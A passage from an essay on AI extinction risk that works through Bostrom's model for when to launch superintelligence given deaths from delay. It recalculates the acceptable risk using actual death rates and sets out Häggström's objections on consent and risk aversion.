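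The natural extinction rate would help the case for AI only if AI reduced it, and there is little to reduce. Suppose AI brought a one-off 2% risk of extinction and then removed every natural threat. At a natural risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, that protection would take more than 17,000 years to offset the initial risk. Aaronson's 2% therefore depends on AI preventing human-made disasters such as nuclear war. Humanity's survival so far puts no upper limit on the risk of such disasters, because our ancestors never faced them, and estimates of that risk are open to much the same doubts as estimates of AI risk.

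### The lives lost by waiting

Bostrom makes the best recent argument that even a large risk may be worth taking. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now gives a longer average life than never launching when

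(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

A ban need not last forever, so Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. It is worth waiting another year as long as the fall in the risk outweighs the chance of dying that year. In the basic version of his model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

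(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it and r is the speed at which research reduces the risk.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, which fits a life expectancy of 40 years if people are equally likely to die at any age. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the population a year, because most deaths come in old age. A short delay would therefore cost fewer lives than his model assumes, and the lower death rate makes it worth waiting for a safer system:

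| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk at launch with Bostrom's death rate | Risk at launch with the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.3% |

Even 0.3% is 300,000 times Russell's yearly ceiling, although people would take that risk only once. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, likewise found that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to accept. It also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk, which is a reason not to leave the choice to them.

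These results count only people alive now. At the present death rate, about 62 million people die during a year's delay. If 10^16 future people count equally, reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 160 million would outweigh those deaths. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be right if future people count equally. In an online discussion of his new paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but thought it worth working out what follows from doing so.

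Most people would also refuse such a gamble for themselves. Bostrom concedes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even though their life expectancy would be unchanged. He allows for this in later versions of the model, and the recommended delays are somewhat longer. But Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

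Häggström's strongest criticism is that Bostrom ignores consent. A surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed, but a company that launched superintelligence would endanger everyone, including people who had refused. A ban also overrides some people's wishes, since a dying person might want to take the chance. But making that person wait leaves them with an illness they already have, while allowing the launch exposes healthy people to a new danger.

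The harm from delay is a serious argument against a permanent ban. Bostrom fears that an international ban meant to be temporary might become permanent, and that enforcing it could lead to a totalitarian world government. But he sees some promise in the United States and China briefly suspending large training runs, with inspections, when dangerous systems are close. His argument also gives little support to developers who want to take more risk with less capable AI, since limiting a chatbot's help with pathogens would sacrifice few of the lives he hopes superintelligence would save.
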